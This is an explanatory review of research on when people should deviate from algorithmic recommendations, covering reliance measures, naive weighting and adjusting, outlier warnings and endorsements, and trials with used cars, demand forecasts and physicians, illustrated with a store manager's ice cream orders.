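# Teaching people when to deviate from algorithmic recommendations, and how far the training generalises

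## What does it mean to deviate well from an algorithm's recommendation?

Algorithms now help people decide whom to hire, which loans to grant, how to treat a patient and how much stock a shop should order, and in many of these settings a person makes the final decision. The algorithm's *recommendation* may be a prediction (how many units will sell) or a choice (grant the loan or refuse it). Any change the person makes to it is a *deviation*, whether they adjust a number by five per cent or reject the recommendation entirely.

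People are usually left free to deviate from an algorithm's recommendations so that they can catch its errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this a central promise of keeping a human in the loop, but add that in practice people often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, so they follow bad ones and override good ones. This is why researchers are interested in whether people can learn when to deviate from an alert, a lesson or some practice.

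Take a store manager who orders ice cream for the weekend. A forecasting system recommends 120 tubs for Saturday, on the strength of past sales, the season and the price. On most Saturdays she should order 120, because the forecast draws on years of sales that she cannot hold in her head. Two circumstances can change that. She may have *private information*, meaning information with predictive value that the algorithm does not use: the council is closing the road for a street fair, say, and no field in the system records street fairs. Or Saturday may be an *outlier*, a case unlike the data behind the algorithm, such as a day four degrees hotter than any in the sales records. (An *inlier* is a case that resembles those data.)

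The street fair and the record heat are different kinds of reason to deviate. Because she knows about the fair, she can tell which way to change the order and roughly how far. From the heat, she knows only that the forecast is less reliable than usual, and her own guess about such an unfamiliar day may be even less reliable. So a deviation helps only where her judgement is likely to beat the algorithm's in that case. People often get this wrong in both directions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on the algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and on themselves when it was less valuable. One suspected cause is naive advice weighting, the habit of averaging one's own estimate and the algorithm's using the same weights in every case.

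*Over-adherence*, which many papers call overreliance, means staying too close to a recommendation when the case calls for deviation. *Under-adherence*, or underreliance, means moving away from a recommendation that the person should have kept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who described the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997. Psychologists have since proposed causes for both errors: automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that can set in after people see one err. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. A manager who distrusts a forecast may still follow it because the delivery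 lorry leaves in ten minutes.

The most important skill to teach is *discrimination*, which means deviating more in cases that warrant it than in cases that do not. A person can deviate more or less overall without getting better at this.

Most researchers count reliance as appropriate when a person follows correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that nobody knows at the time which recommendations are correct. They instead compare a person's decisions with what a rational person would do with the same information. If the forecast is right on nine Saturdays in ten and the manager knows nothing extra, following it is the right policy on all ten, including the one when it is wrong and she is left with melted stock. Most experiments still score people against the outcome, which is tolerable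 over many cases but misleading for any single one.

### Why the amount of deviation is a poor measure

How often people follow an algorithm is a poor measure of how well they use it. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten decisions, each with two options, in which the algorithm is right seven times and a person follows seven of its recommendations, an adherence rate of 70%. If she follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, she scores 100%. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three correct ones, she scores 40%.

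They also work out what happens when a person's deviations fall at random. Write *a* for the algorithm's accuracy and *A* for the share of recommendations the person follows. In a two-way choice her expected accuracy is then

*a* × *A* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *A*).

If both are 70%, the result is 58%. The expression rises with *A* whenever the algorithm does better than a coin flip. So anything that makes people more compliant, such as a more confident tone, will raise their accuracy even if they have learned nothing about where the algorithm fails.

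A preregistered experiment on used cars shows both problems in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, to each judge 16 listings as "reasonable" or "overpriced". Participants saw photographs, technical details, the asking price and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answer for every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

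Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. Of these, 20.8 percentage points were overrides of correct advice and 9.7 were overrides of incorrect advice. The rest of the picture follows by arithmetic:

| Share of all trials | Kept | Overridden | Total | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% | about 28% |
| AI incorrect | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% | about 39% |
| All trials | 69.5% | 30.5% | 100% | 30.5% |

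Because the choice had only two options, overriding a wrong verdict always produced the right answer. Participants were therefore right in 63.9% of cases, the 54.2% where they accepted a right verdict plus the 9.7% where they overrode a wrong one. They would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict.

They did have some ability to tell wrong advice from right, overriding 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right. If the same number of overrides had fallen at random, the formula above gives an accuracy of just under 60%, so their choice of cases added about four points. But people who can spot some of an algorithm's errors can still lose accuracy by overriding it, because in a two-way choice an override helps only if the advice is more likely wrong than right. Only 32% of their overrides were of wrong advice, compared with the 25% expected from random overrides.

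The 39% figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from only 16 listings where the AI was wrong, so a few unusual cars could shift it. Participants also earned a flat fee and never learned whether they had been right. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how well participants would have done alone.

Mishra and colleagues tested a change to the display. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, a written explanation, or all of these. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the full display, but most of that gain can be explained by people following the AI more often, without getting better at telling when it was wrong. Participants with the full display followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less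 often (35.4% against 43.8%), and their total adherence was about nine points higher. When an AI is right 75% of the time, each extra point of indiscriminate following adds half a point of accuracy, so the higher adherence alone would be expected to produce about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained.

The display influenced people even when it carried no information. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two partial verdicts matched. People still took a match as confirmation. Showing them one raised their acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%.

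### How researchers measure reliance

If neither adherence nor accuracy is enough on its own, researchers need to measure separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. They have not agreed on how to do this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They sort the studies' definitions into three views.

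Ten studies take what they call the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, whatever the person would have thought unaided. Ten take the appropriateness view, which requires the person's own answer before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that count under this view. When the person is initially right and the AI is wrong, or the reverse, she can keep her answer or switch to the AI's. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer when she is right and the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which she switches when she is wrong and the AI is right.

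Suppose the store manager's initial judgement is wrong and the algorithm is right in 20 cases, and she switches to the algorithm's answer in 12 of them. In another 10 cases she is initially right and the algorithm is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 7. Her relative AI reliance is 60% and her relative self-reliance is 70%. Anything that only makes her trust the algorithm more will raise the first figure and lower the second. Getting better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones should raise at least one figure without lowering the other.

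The remaining two studies use the dominance view, which distinguishes beneficial from detrimental influence of the technology on the person. It also classifies cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

These definitions can produce different over-reliance rates from identical behaviour. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer and the person sticks with it. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, but the appropriateness view excludes the trial because nobody can say that the advice changed anything. Over-reliance rates are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the definitions match.

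Final accuracy was the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, used in 16 of the 22 studies, compared with 10 for relative AI reliance and 9 for relative self-reliance. Many studies added questionnaires on trust, confidence or usefulness, which can help explain behaviour but cannot replace measuring it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors alongside questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI instead of building one, and few followed reliance over time. Interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

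When the recommendation is a number, as with the ice cream, right and wrong are matters of degree. A common measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the recommendation. If she first thought 100 tubs, the algorithm said 120 and she ordered 110, the weight is 0.5. An average weight across cases has the same flaw as an adherence rate, because it doesn't show whether the weight falls when she knows about the street fair and stays high when she does not.

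Guo and colleagues offer the most careful separation of the two kinds of error. They compare a person's average payoff, *B*, with two benchmarks. One, *R*, is the payoff of a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own initial answer and the AI's, and picks between the two answers. The other, *Rᵐ*, is the payoff of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but chooses the best cases for it. The total shortfall then splits:

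*R* − *B* = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) + (*Rᵐ* − *B*).

The term *R* − *Rᵐ* is the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall. The term *Rᵐ* − *B*, called discrimination loss, is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Both losses are divided by the gain a rational person could get from combining the two answers instead of always using the better source. This puts results from different experiments on one scale.

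They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants had followed the AI more than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations did not help. In the reanalysis, the excess lowered participants' performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If that is right, making those participants more sceptical would have improved their performance by almost nothing.

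The main calculation treats each observed outcome as if a rational person could have foreseen it, which sets the benchmarks too high and probably inflates discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser, more conservative benchmark and report that their conclusions held. The exact size of discrimination loss is therefore less certain than the finding that it exceeds the other term.

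### Three kinds of teaching

Attempts to improve people's deviations differ in the information they give people and when they give it. Some attach an alert to each case. A *warning* marks a case where the recommendation may be unreliable ("few past days resemble this one"), while an *endorsement* marks a case of the kind the algorithm handles well. Because the alerts identify these cases for her, the manager doesn't have to learn to recognise them, so she may be no better at deviating than before if the alerts are removed.

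Other interventions instruct people before the task. *Feature transparency* means telling people which variables the algorithm uses, so that the manager can work out for herself that street fairs are missing. Examples, rules and practice with feedback are meant to teach people where the algorithm is strong and weak. Researchers call this *onboarding* when it happens in a teaching phase before first use. All of these methods require more of learners, who must spot the relevant cases unaided, but they may also produce *transfer*, an effect on cases, tasks or settings other than those in the training.

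*General cautions* are statements that the algorithm can make mistakes, or AI literacy courses that teach no more than that, without identifying specific cases. They can make the manager deviate more often and might make her think harder, but if she gets better at choosing when to deviate, the information has to come from her.

Mishra and colleagues observe that the interventions that have improved discrimination gave people information about reliability: how likely a recommendation was to be correct, how uncertain the system was, or which kinds of case it tended to get wrong. Their own display described how the AI had reached its recommendation, and people could not use that to judge the particular car.

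### What a comparison must contain

To show that any of this teaching improved discrimination between recommendations worth keeping and those worth changing, an experiment needs at least a control group that sees the same recommendations on the same cases without the teaching. Comparing the taught group with people who had no algorithm would mix the effect of the teaching with the effect of the advice. The cases must also include both kinds of recommendation, with separate results for each. If the algorithm fails in every case, a warning that makes people distrust it everywhere will seem to have improved their discrimination.

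An even better design adds a group that gets the push without the information. For warnings, this could be a general caution, or the same alerts scattered over cases at random. If people who see well-placed warnings deviate as often as people who see random ones, but in better cases, the improvement came from the warnings' content. The meaningless agreement in the used-car study was in effect such a control, and it showed how much of a cue's influence can be mere persuasion. Without such a group, researchers can at least calculate what an indiscriminate shift of the same size would have produced, as with the 4.6 points above, or use the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, which holds adherence fixed.

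The experiment should also measure how well people do on their own, because they may have nothing to add to the algorithm's recommendation. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews, they found the AI so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by also considering her own view, so teaching could not have helped much. Experimenters can measure unaided performance by asking for an answer before revealing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may then anchor on their first answer, and that in many real jobs the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Using a separate group that works unaided avoids the anchoring but cannot show who changed their mind.

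Participants in the used-car experiment showed no detectable gain in discrimination, but the experiment could have missed a small one. It could reliably detect only a main effect on accuracy of 3.7 points or more, and only a quarter of its trials involved wrong advice.

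## Why do people deviate by much the same amount in every case?

Participants in the used-car experiment could only accept or override a verdict. When the recommendation is a number, researchers can also measure how far each person moved it, and whether they moved it further in the cases that called for it. Two papers by overlapping teams found that people vary their adjustments too little from case to case. The papers suggest that people apply one rule to every case. In one paper the rule is a fixed weight on the algorithm's number, and in the other it is an adjustment of roughly the same size each time. Either rule works well enough when the cases are alike.

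### One weight for every case

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) models an outcome that depends on public features, which the algorithm uses, and private features, which only the person knows. For the store manager, past sales, the season and the price are public, while the street fair is private.

In the simplest case, the effects of the public features and the private information add up. If the algorithm makes good use of the public features, someone who doesn't know about the fair can't expect to beat its forecast. For someone who does know, the best prediction is the forecast plus the extra sales the fair will bring, so the right deviation is the effect of the private information on sales.

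People tend to do something else. They form their own estimate of the whole number and settle somewhere between it and the algorithm's. Written as a formula, the weight of advice is

*w* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Rearranged, this becomes

final = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × initial.

The manager keeps her own estimate at a weight of 0 and adopts the recommendation at a weight of 1. A naive weigher uses the same *w* for every product, whether or not she has useful private information about it.

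Suppose the algorithm recommends 100 ice lollies and 100 loaves of bread for the Saturday of the fair. The fair will increase demand by 40 lollies but only 2 loaves. Before seeing the recommendations, the manager would have ordered 130 lollies and 85 loaves. She gives the algorithm's recommendation and her own estimate equal weight for both products.

| | Lollies | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's recommendation | 100 | 100 |
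| Worth of her private information | +40 | +2 |
| Her own guess | 130 | 85 |
| Her final order (weight of one half) | 115 | 92.5 |
| Best answer | 140 | 102 |
| Shortfall | 25 | 9.5 |

She raises the lolly order by 15 when she should raise it by 40, which is over-adherence. She cuts the bread order by 7.5 when she should raise it by 2, so she under-adheres and also adjusts in the wrong direction.

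No other weight between 0 and 1 would fix this. Any such weight gives an answer between her guess and the recommendation, so her lolly order stays between 100 and 130 and her bread order between 85 and 100, and both best answers lie outside those ranges. With luckier guesses, a weight could reach the best answer, but she would need a different weight for each product. For example, if she had guessed 150 lollies and 110 loaves, the right weights would have been 0.2 for lollies and 0.8 for bread.

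The trouble is that her guess mixes two things. One is her knowledge of the fair, which the algorithm lacks. The other is her own reading of past sales, season and price, which the algorithm has already read, and probably better. Write *p* for the worth of the private information and *e* for the error that she makes in reading the public features. Her guess is then the recommendation plus *p* plus *e*. For lollies *e* is −10, and for loaves it is −17. Putting this guess into the weighting formula and subtracting the best answer gives

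miss = (1 − *w*) × *e* − *w* × *p*.

A higher weight on the algorithm removes more of her misreading, but it also loses more of what she knows about the fair. For lollies, a weight of one half leaves 5 of her 10 units of error and omits 20 of the 40 extra sales, which together make up the shortfall of 25. For loaves, nearly all of the shortfall comes from her misreading.

The formula also shows the limits of teaching someone a better average weight. Suppose that *e* and *p* vary independently around zero from product to product, each with a typical size (standard deviation) of 20. The best constant weight is then one half, which leaves a typical miss of about 14. If the manager instead added only her estimate of *p* to the recommendation, her typical miss would equal her typical error in judging the fair, so she would do better than the best constant weight as long as that error stayed below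 14.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had made a related argument in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, about how to feed human judgement into an algorithm. People are usually asked for their own forecast. The paper proposes asking them instead how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for information it does not use. In its models, human judgement contains random error, and the paper proves that because of this error the adjustment question produces more accurate predictions than the forecast question. In the example, the manager would answer "+40" and "+2", and her misreading of the bread sales would not enter the calculation.

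In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and had an algorithm's prediction for each. They leaned towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, though some may have varied the weight too little rather than not at all. The researchers estimate that this bias raised prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In two further experiments, they reduced the error by telling people which features the algorithm used and by steering them away from averaging.

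### One adjustment for every case

The second paper, *Warnings and Endorsements* by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, concerns cases where the algorithm becomes less reliable. It looks at predictions for inliers and outliers, such as the ordinary Saturdays and the record-breaking hot one. The researchers treat the person's job as correcting the AI's bias, which is the amount by which its prediction is off in each case. Ideally, people would adjust more on outliers than on inliers. They hypothesise that people's adjustments are too similar across the two, a tendency they call naive adjusting.

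Suppose the best adjustment is 2 on an inlier and 40 on an outlier, and a person adjusts both by 15. She misses by 13 on the inlier and 25 on the outlier, for a total error of 38. If she adjusts both by 30, she misses by 28 and 10, and the total is still 38, as it is for any uniform adjustment between 2 and 40. Telling her to trust the algorithm more or less therefore only moves the error from one kind of case to the other.

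Real outliers are rarer than this. With nine inliers for every outlier, adjusting every case by 15 gives a total miss of 142 over the ten cases, while adjusting every case by 2 gives a total of 38, all on the outlier. So a person who cannot tell the cases apart would do best, on average, to make only small adjustments to the algorithm's recommendations. Whether that is acceptable to a shop depends on how much one very bad Saturday costs it.

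To test the hypothesis, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues ran an online experiment in which some participants saw both inliers and outliers, while others saw only one kind. Participants who saw both did not vary their adjustments enough between the two. Their absolute deviation from the optimal prediction was 143% to 176% higher than that of participants who saw only one kind.

These percentages look much worse than the 20% to 61% in the demand experiment, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Distance from the optimal prediction leaves out luck that nobody could have foreseen, while prediction error includes it if researchers measure the error against what actually happened. The same bad habit then increases prediction error by a smaller percentage because the starting figure is larger.

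The comparison with the single-kind groups is the most informative part of the design, because a person who adjusts every case by the same amount can do well when all the cases are outliers or all are inliers, but not when the two are mixed. Consistent with this, participants who faced only outliers came closer to the optimal predictions, so people were able to make corrections that suited outliers. Participants who faced the mixture failed to switch between large and small corrections.

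The design does not show whether participants failed to recognise the outliers or recognised them and still adjusted too little. The difference affects whether the behaviour should be called a bias, because someone who cannot tell an inlier from an outlier should adjust by an amount between the ideals for each. In a later experiment, a warning shown on outliers reduced participants' deviation from the optimal prediction, which suggests that failure to recognise outliers was at least part of the problem.

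The two habits can also be hard to tell apart in data. A person who uses a constant weight makes larger adjustments when she disagrees more with the algorithm. Suppose the manager's guess is 60 above the forecast on the record-breaking Saturday and 10 above it on an ordinary one. With a weight of one half, she adjusts by 30 and 5. If the best adjustments are 40 and 2, hers are too similar, as they would be if she were adjusting naively.

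### Do people simply dislike algorithms?

An older explanation for poor deviations is algorithm aversion. Research has found that people tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less than a human's, even when the algorithm's are smaller. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also cites Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 professional forecasters, which found that many either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. If aversion were the only cause, training would only need to make people more willing to follow the algorithm.

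Other evidence suggests that people favour algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes earlier experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues on logic problems, in which people found an argument more convincing if they thought an expert system, not a person, had produced it. The preference persisted after they had seen the system make errors. The paper's own subtitle is "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment". People's general attitude to algorithms therefore seems to vary with the task and setting.

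Neither dislike nor fondness can explain the patterns above. Dislike should make people deviate too much everywhere, and fondness should make them deviate too little everywhere. But Balakrishnan and colleagues describe both errors in the same people, who over-adhere when their private information is valuable and under-adhere when it is not. Dislike also can't explain the outlier experiment, because participants who saw only inliers would have had as much reason to tamper with the AI's predictions as those who saw the mixture, yet the results were much worse with the mixture.

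### The wish for control

Another possible explanation is that people change recommendations because they want some say in the result. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether having a say makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In their first study, 288 participants in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. The researchers told them, truthfully, that a statistical model used only the nine variables they would see and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned up to $5 for accuracy.

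One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. Only 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. A third group could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. A fourth group didn't have to choose. They received the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked.

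Having some control over the model's forecasts made people much more likely to use it, and so more accurate, even though people's adjustments often make algorithmic forecasts worse. Participants who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.71 on average. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were just as willing to use an algorithm when they could change its forecasts only slightly as when they could change them a lot.

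Participants in the fourth group had almost no private information to justify deviating, since the model used everything they could see. They still moved its forecasts by 8.18 percentiles on average. People who forecast without seeing the model's numbers ended up 18.66 percentiles away from them. If the fourth group's unaided forecasts would have been about as far from the model's, its members gave the model a weight of about 0.56, close to a plain average. This calculation compares different people and yields only an overall weight, so it cannot show that individuals gave the model the same weight for every student.

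The wish for control could therefore explain some unnecessary deviation. A manager who wants a say in every order might make a small change to each, which would look much like naive adjusting. But she would presumably want that say whether her cases were all inliers, all outliers or a mixture, so the wish for control cannot explain why participants with the mixture did so much worse. It also gives her no reason to make only small changes to outliers, where she has good grounds for a large one. The wish for control seems to matter more for whether people accept an algorithm at all. Once they have accepted it, they still need to know which of its recommendations to change.

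### Overconfidence and double counting

Overconfidence is harder to dismiss. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who fact-check with AI predictions respond too little to the AI. They attribute this more to people overrating the precision of their own information than to people underrating the AI. Overconfidence lowers *w* in the weighting formula, so it could explain why someone's usual weight on the algorithm is too low, but not why she uses the same weight for lollies and bread. It would help her with the lollies, because her own guess of 130 is closer to 140 than her half-and-half order of 115, but it would hurt her with the bread.

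The same person can be overconfident and also give the algorithm a constant weight, and the two problems need different remedies. Convincing the manager that her guesses are worse than she thinks would raise her weight on the algorithm for every product. Her bread order would improve, but she would make less use of what she knows about the fair. In the experiments on private information and outliers, the harm came from people failing to vary their response, which correcting overconfidence does not address.

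Another mistake, which researchers call correlation neglect, is more fundamental to naive weighting. When two judgements rest partly on the same evidence, a person who treats them as separate counts that evidence twice. For example, a radiologist may see a faint shadow on an X-ray, and the AI may also flag the patient. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds less than a second opinion based on different evidence would. Mishra and colleagues' used-car buyers made a similar mistake when they took a meaningless match between two partial verdicts as confirmation.

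Radiologists do seem to make this error. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz say radiologists get disappointing results with AI because they give its information too little weight relative to their own and ignore the correlation between the two (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of a person who has private information and an AI recommendation and may combine them imperfectly. In that model, how much the AI adds to what the person already knows is one of the two main factors that determine whether assistance helps.

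The weight the store manager's guess deserves depends on how much it adds to what the algorithm already uses. Her guess for bread rests almost entirely on public information already in the forecast, so it deserves almost no weight. Her guess for lollies contains 40 units of knowledge that the forecast lacks. She cannot tell which guess deserves more weight unless she knows what went into the forecast. This is a reason to expect that telling people which features an algorithm uses would help them more than telling them how accurate it is on average.

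Some of these researchers doubt that it is worth having people combine their judgement with an AI's at all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that the best policy in their setting automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. Letting people see the prediction added a negligible benefit over automating the confident cases alone. In radiology, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless someone can correct the radiologists' mistakes.

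## Do warnings and endorsements on single cases help?

People who adjust every case by about the same amount might do better if someone pointed out which cases were different. The note beside the store manager's forecast could read "hotter than any day in the sales records" on a record-hot Saturday and "similar to many past days" on an ordinary one. She would still have to decide how far to adjust the forecast.

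After demonstrating naive adjusting, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested warnings and endorsements in a second experiment. The warning appears when a case's feature values make it an outlier, and the endorsement appears when they make it an inlier. They measured how far participants were from the optimal prediction and compared them with people who saw no alerts.

| Alerts shown | Cut in deviation from the optimal prediction | Deviation left (no alerts = 100) |
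|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Endorsements only | 28% | 72 |
| Warnings only | 35% | 65 |
| Both | 49% | 51 |

These are large effects for a line of text. In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers deviated roughly 2.4 to 2.8 times as much as people who saw only one kind. If people in the second experiment started from a similar level, both alerts together would have reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.4 times, removing about four fifths of the excess. Warnings alone would have removed a little over half. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two experiments.

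The alerts also made participants' adjustments differ more between inliers and outliers, so the gain did not come only from people making larger or smaller adjustments in every case.

Warnings helped somewhat more than endorsements, possibly because people's worst errors come from accepting bad recommendations. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) cites a study by Chiang and Yin, who found that people tend to rely too much on algorithms when a case is unlike the training data.

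A warning helps only someone who can improve on the recommendation after a closer look. Participants in the first experiment corrected outliers reasonably well when they saw only outliers, but the store manager may be worse placed. Suppose she learns that the forecast for the hot Saturday is probably off by 40 tubs, but not in which direction. If she leaves it alone, she misses by 40. If she moves it by 40, she either hits the target or misses by 80, so moving it helps on average only if she picks the right direction more than half the time. Picking the direction is easy for ice cream in a heatwave, but it would be much harder for a product that nobody has sold in such weather, such as a new kind of bread.

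### Why an endorsement adds anything to a warning

Warnings alone left participants with 65% of the original deviation, and warnings with endorsements left them with 51%. Adding endorsements therefore cut the remaining deviation by about a fifth (14 out of 65). That estimate is less certain than either average because it is based on the difference between them.

It is a little odd that endorsements added anything to warnings. If every outlier gets a warning, a case without one must be an inlier, so a person who understood the system perfectly would learn nothing more from an endorsement. But the manager may not know that the system checks every case, or she may take the lack of a warning to mean that there is no particular information about this Saturday. Warnings also give her a reason to adjust more on days with a warning, but no reason to adjust less on other days. If she has always added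 15 tubs to be safe, she can keep doing so.

In the previous section's example, a person who adjusted every case by 15 missed by 13 on an inlier and 25 on an outlier, a total of 38. A warning that fixed only her outliers would cut the total to 13, an endorsement that fixed only her inliers would cut it to 25, and she would need both to reach zero.

In that example each alert works on its own kind of case, so the two gains add up. In the experiment, warnings alone produced a cut of 35% and endorsements alone a cut of 28%. These sum to 63%, but participants who saw both alerts achieved 49%. If the absence of a warning had been as informative as an endorsement, adding endorsements to warnings should have left the cut at about 35%. The actual result is halfway between 35% and 63%. The simplest reading is that some participants sometimes drew the right conclusion when no warning appeared, and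 the rest needed to see it written down. It is also possible that nobody follows two alerts perfectly, which would reduce the combined effect.

### Which cases count as outliers

The alerts depend only on the feature values of a case, so a shop can compute them at the time of the forecast, before anyone knows how many tubs it will sell.

The simplest rule is a range check. If the ice cream sales records cover temperatures from −5 to 30 degrees, a day at 34 degrees gets a warning. But checking each feature separately misses unusual combinations. A mild day with very little daylight gets no warning if the records contain plenty of mild days and plenty of short ones, even though the combination is unusual.

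Statisticians often handle this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the data while allowing for the way the features move together. (The references in *Warnings and Endorsements* include a 2019 paper by Ghorbani on using it to detect outliers.) For two features, each measured in standard deviations from its mean and with correlation *r*, the squared distance is

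*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose temperature and daylight have a correlation of 0.8. A day that is 1.5 standard deviations warmer and 1.5 standard deviations longer than average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.6, which is unremarkable. A day that is just as warm but 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average has a distance of about 4.7. A range check would pass both days, and a person looking at the raw numbers might well do the same, so an alert probably saves the most effort on days like the second.

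Every rule of this kind needs a cut-off, and some cases will fall just beyond it. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call these cases "fringeliers", meaning data points with features slightly outside the range of the training data. Fringeliers are awkward because the alert is either on or off, while an algorithm becomes unreliable gradually beyond the edge of its data. For example, if the records stop at 30 degrees and the forecast falls short by 10 tubs for each degree above that, the manager should add 40 tubs at 34 degrees but only 5 at 30.5. If she adds her usual 15 on both days, she misses by 25 and 10. If a warning prompts her to add 40 on both, she misses by 0 and 35. Her total error is 35 tubs either way, because the warning reduces it by 25 on the hotter day and increases it by 25 on the other.

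In a third experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues included fringeliers and report that warnings and endorsements still helped. This is reassuring for a shop whose data have no clear boundary. An average gain could still hide worse predictions on the fringeliers themselves, so a designer might show how far outside the range a case lies ("half a degree above the hottest recorded day") instead of only that it is outside.

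A two-way alert may lose information and still leave people better off, because people may make worse use of a precise score. Ruru Hoong reports a randomised experiment in which loan specialists assessed applications with the help of an AI's risk signal. Specialists made significantly better decisions when they saw the signal in a coarse form, divided at a threshold the researchers had derived from theory, than when they saw the full continuous risk score. They also did better than with the loan application alone. The specialists differed a great deal from one another, and a statistical model that tailored the coarse signal to each specialist could improve decisions further as data on their past decisions accumulated.

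### A traffic light for physicians

The adjustment experiments used numerical predictions and alerts based on feature values. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested alerts on medical advice written by a chatbot. Their preprint, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six vignettes (short descriptions of patients) and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

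The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, given as a baseline to set the physicians' expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families. A low rating served as a warning and a high one as an endorsement.

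Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning against a rubric written by experts. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9, *P* = 0.016). This is decent evidence that the two cues helped, but the interval is too wide to show whether the benefit was tiny or substantial.

The experiment also cannot show which cue was responsible for the effect, because the treatment group got both. Only the traffic light could help physicians find the three bad recommendations. The benchmark figure was the same for every vignette, so it could only make them more or less sceptical overall. A third group given only the benchmark figure would have separated the two.

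The mix of cases also favours any intervention that encourages doubt, because half of the recommendations were wrong, which is presumably far more than a physician would tolerate in a tool she used every day. The observed average gain of 7.6 points is consistent with cues that would lower scores if errors were rarer, and with cues that would still raise them slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that the cues raised scores by 20 points on the three flawed recommendations and lowered them by 5 points on the three sound ones, because some physicians wasted effort doubting good advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, but if only one recommendation in ten were flawed, the same cues would lower the average score by 2.5 points. If the cues instead raised scores by about 15 points on flawed recommendations and did no harm on sound ones, the average gain at one error in ten would be about 1.5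 points.

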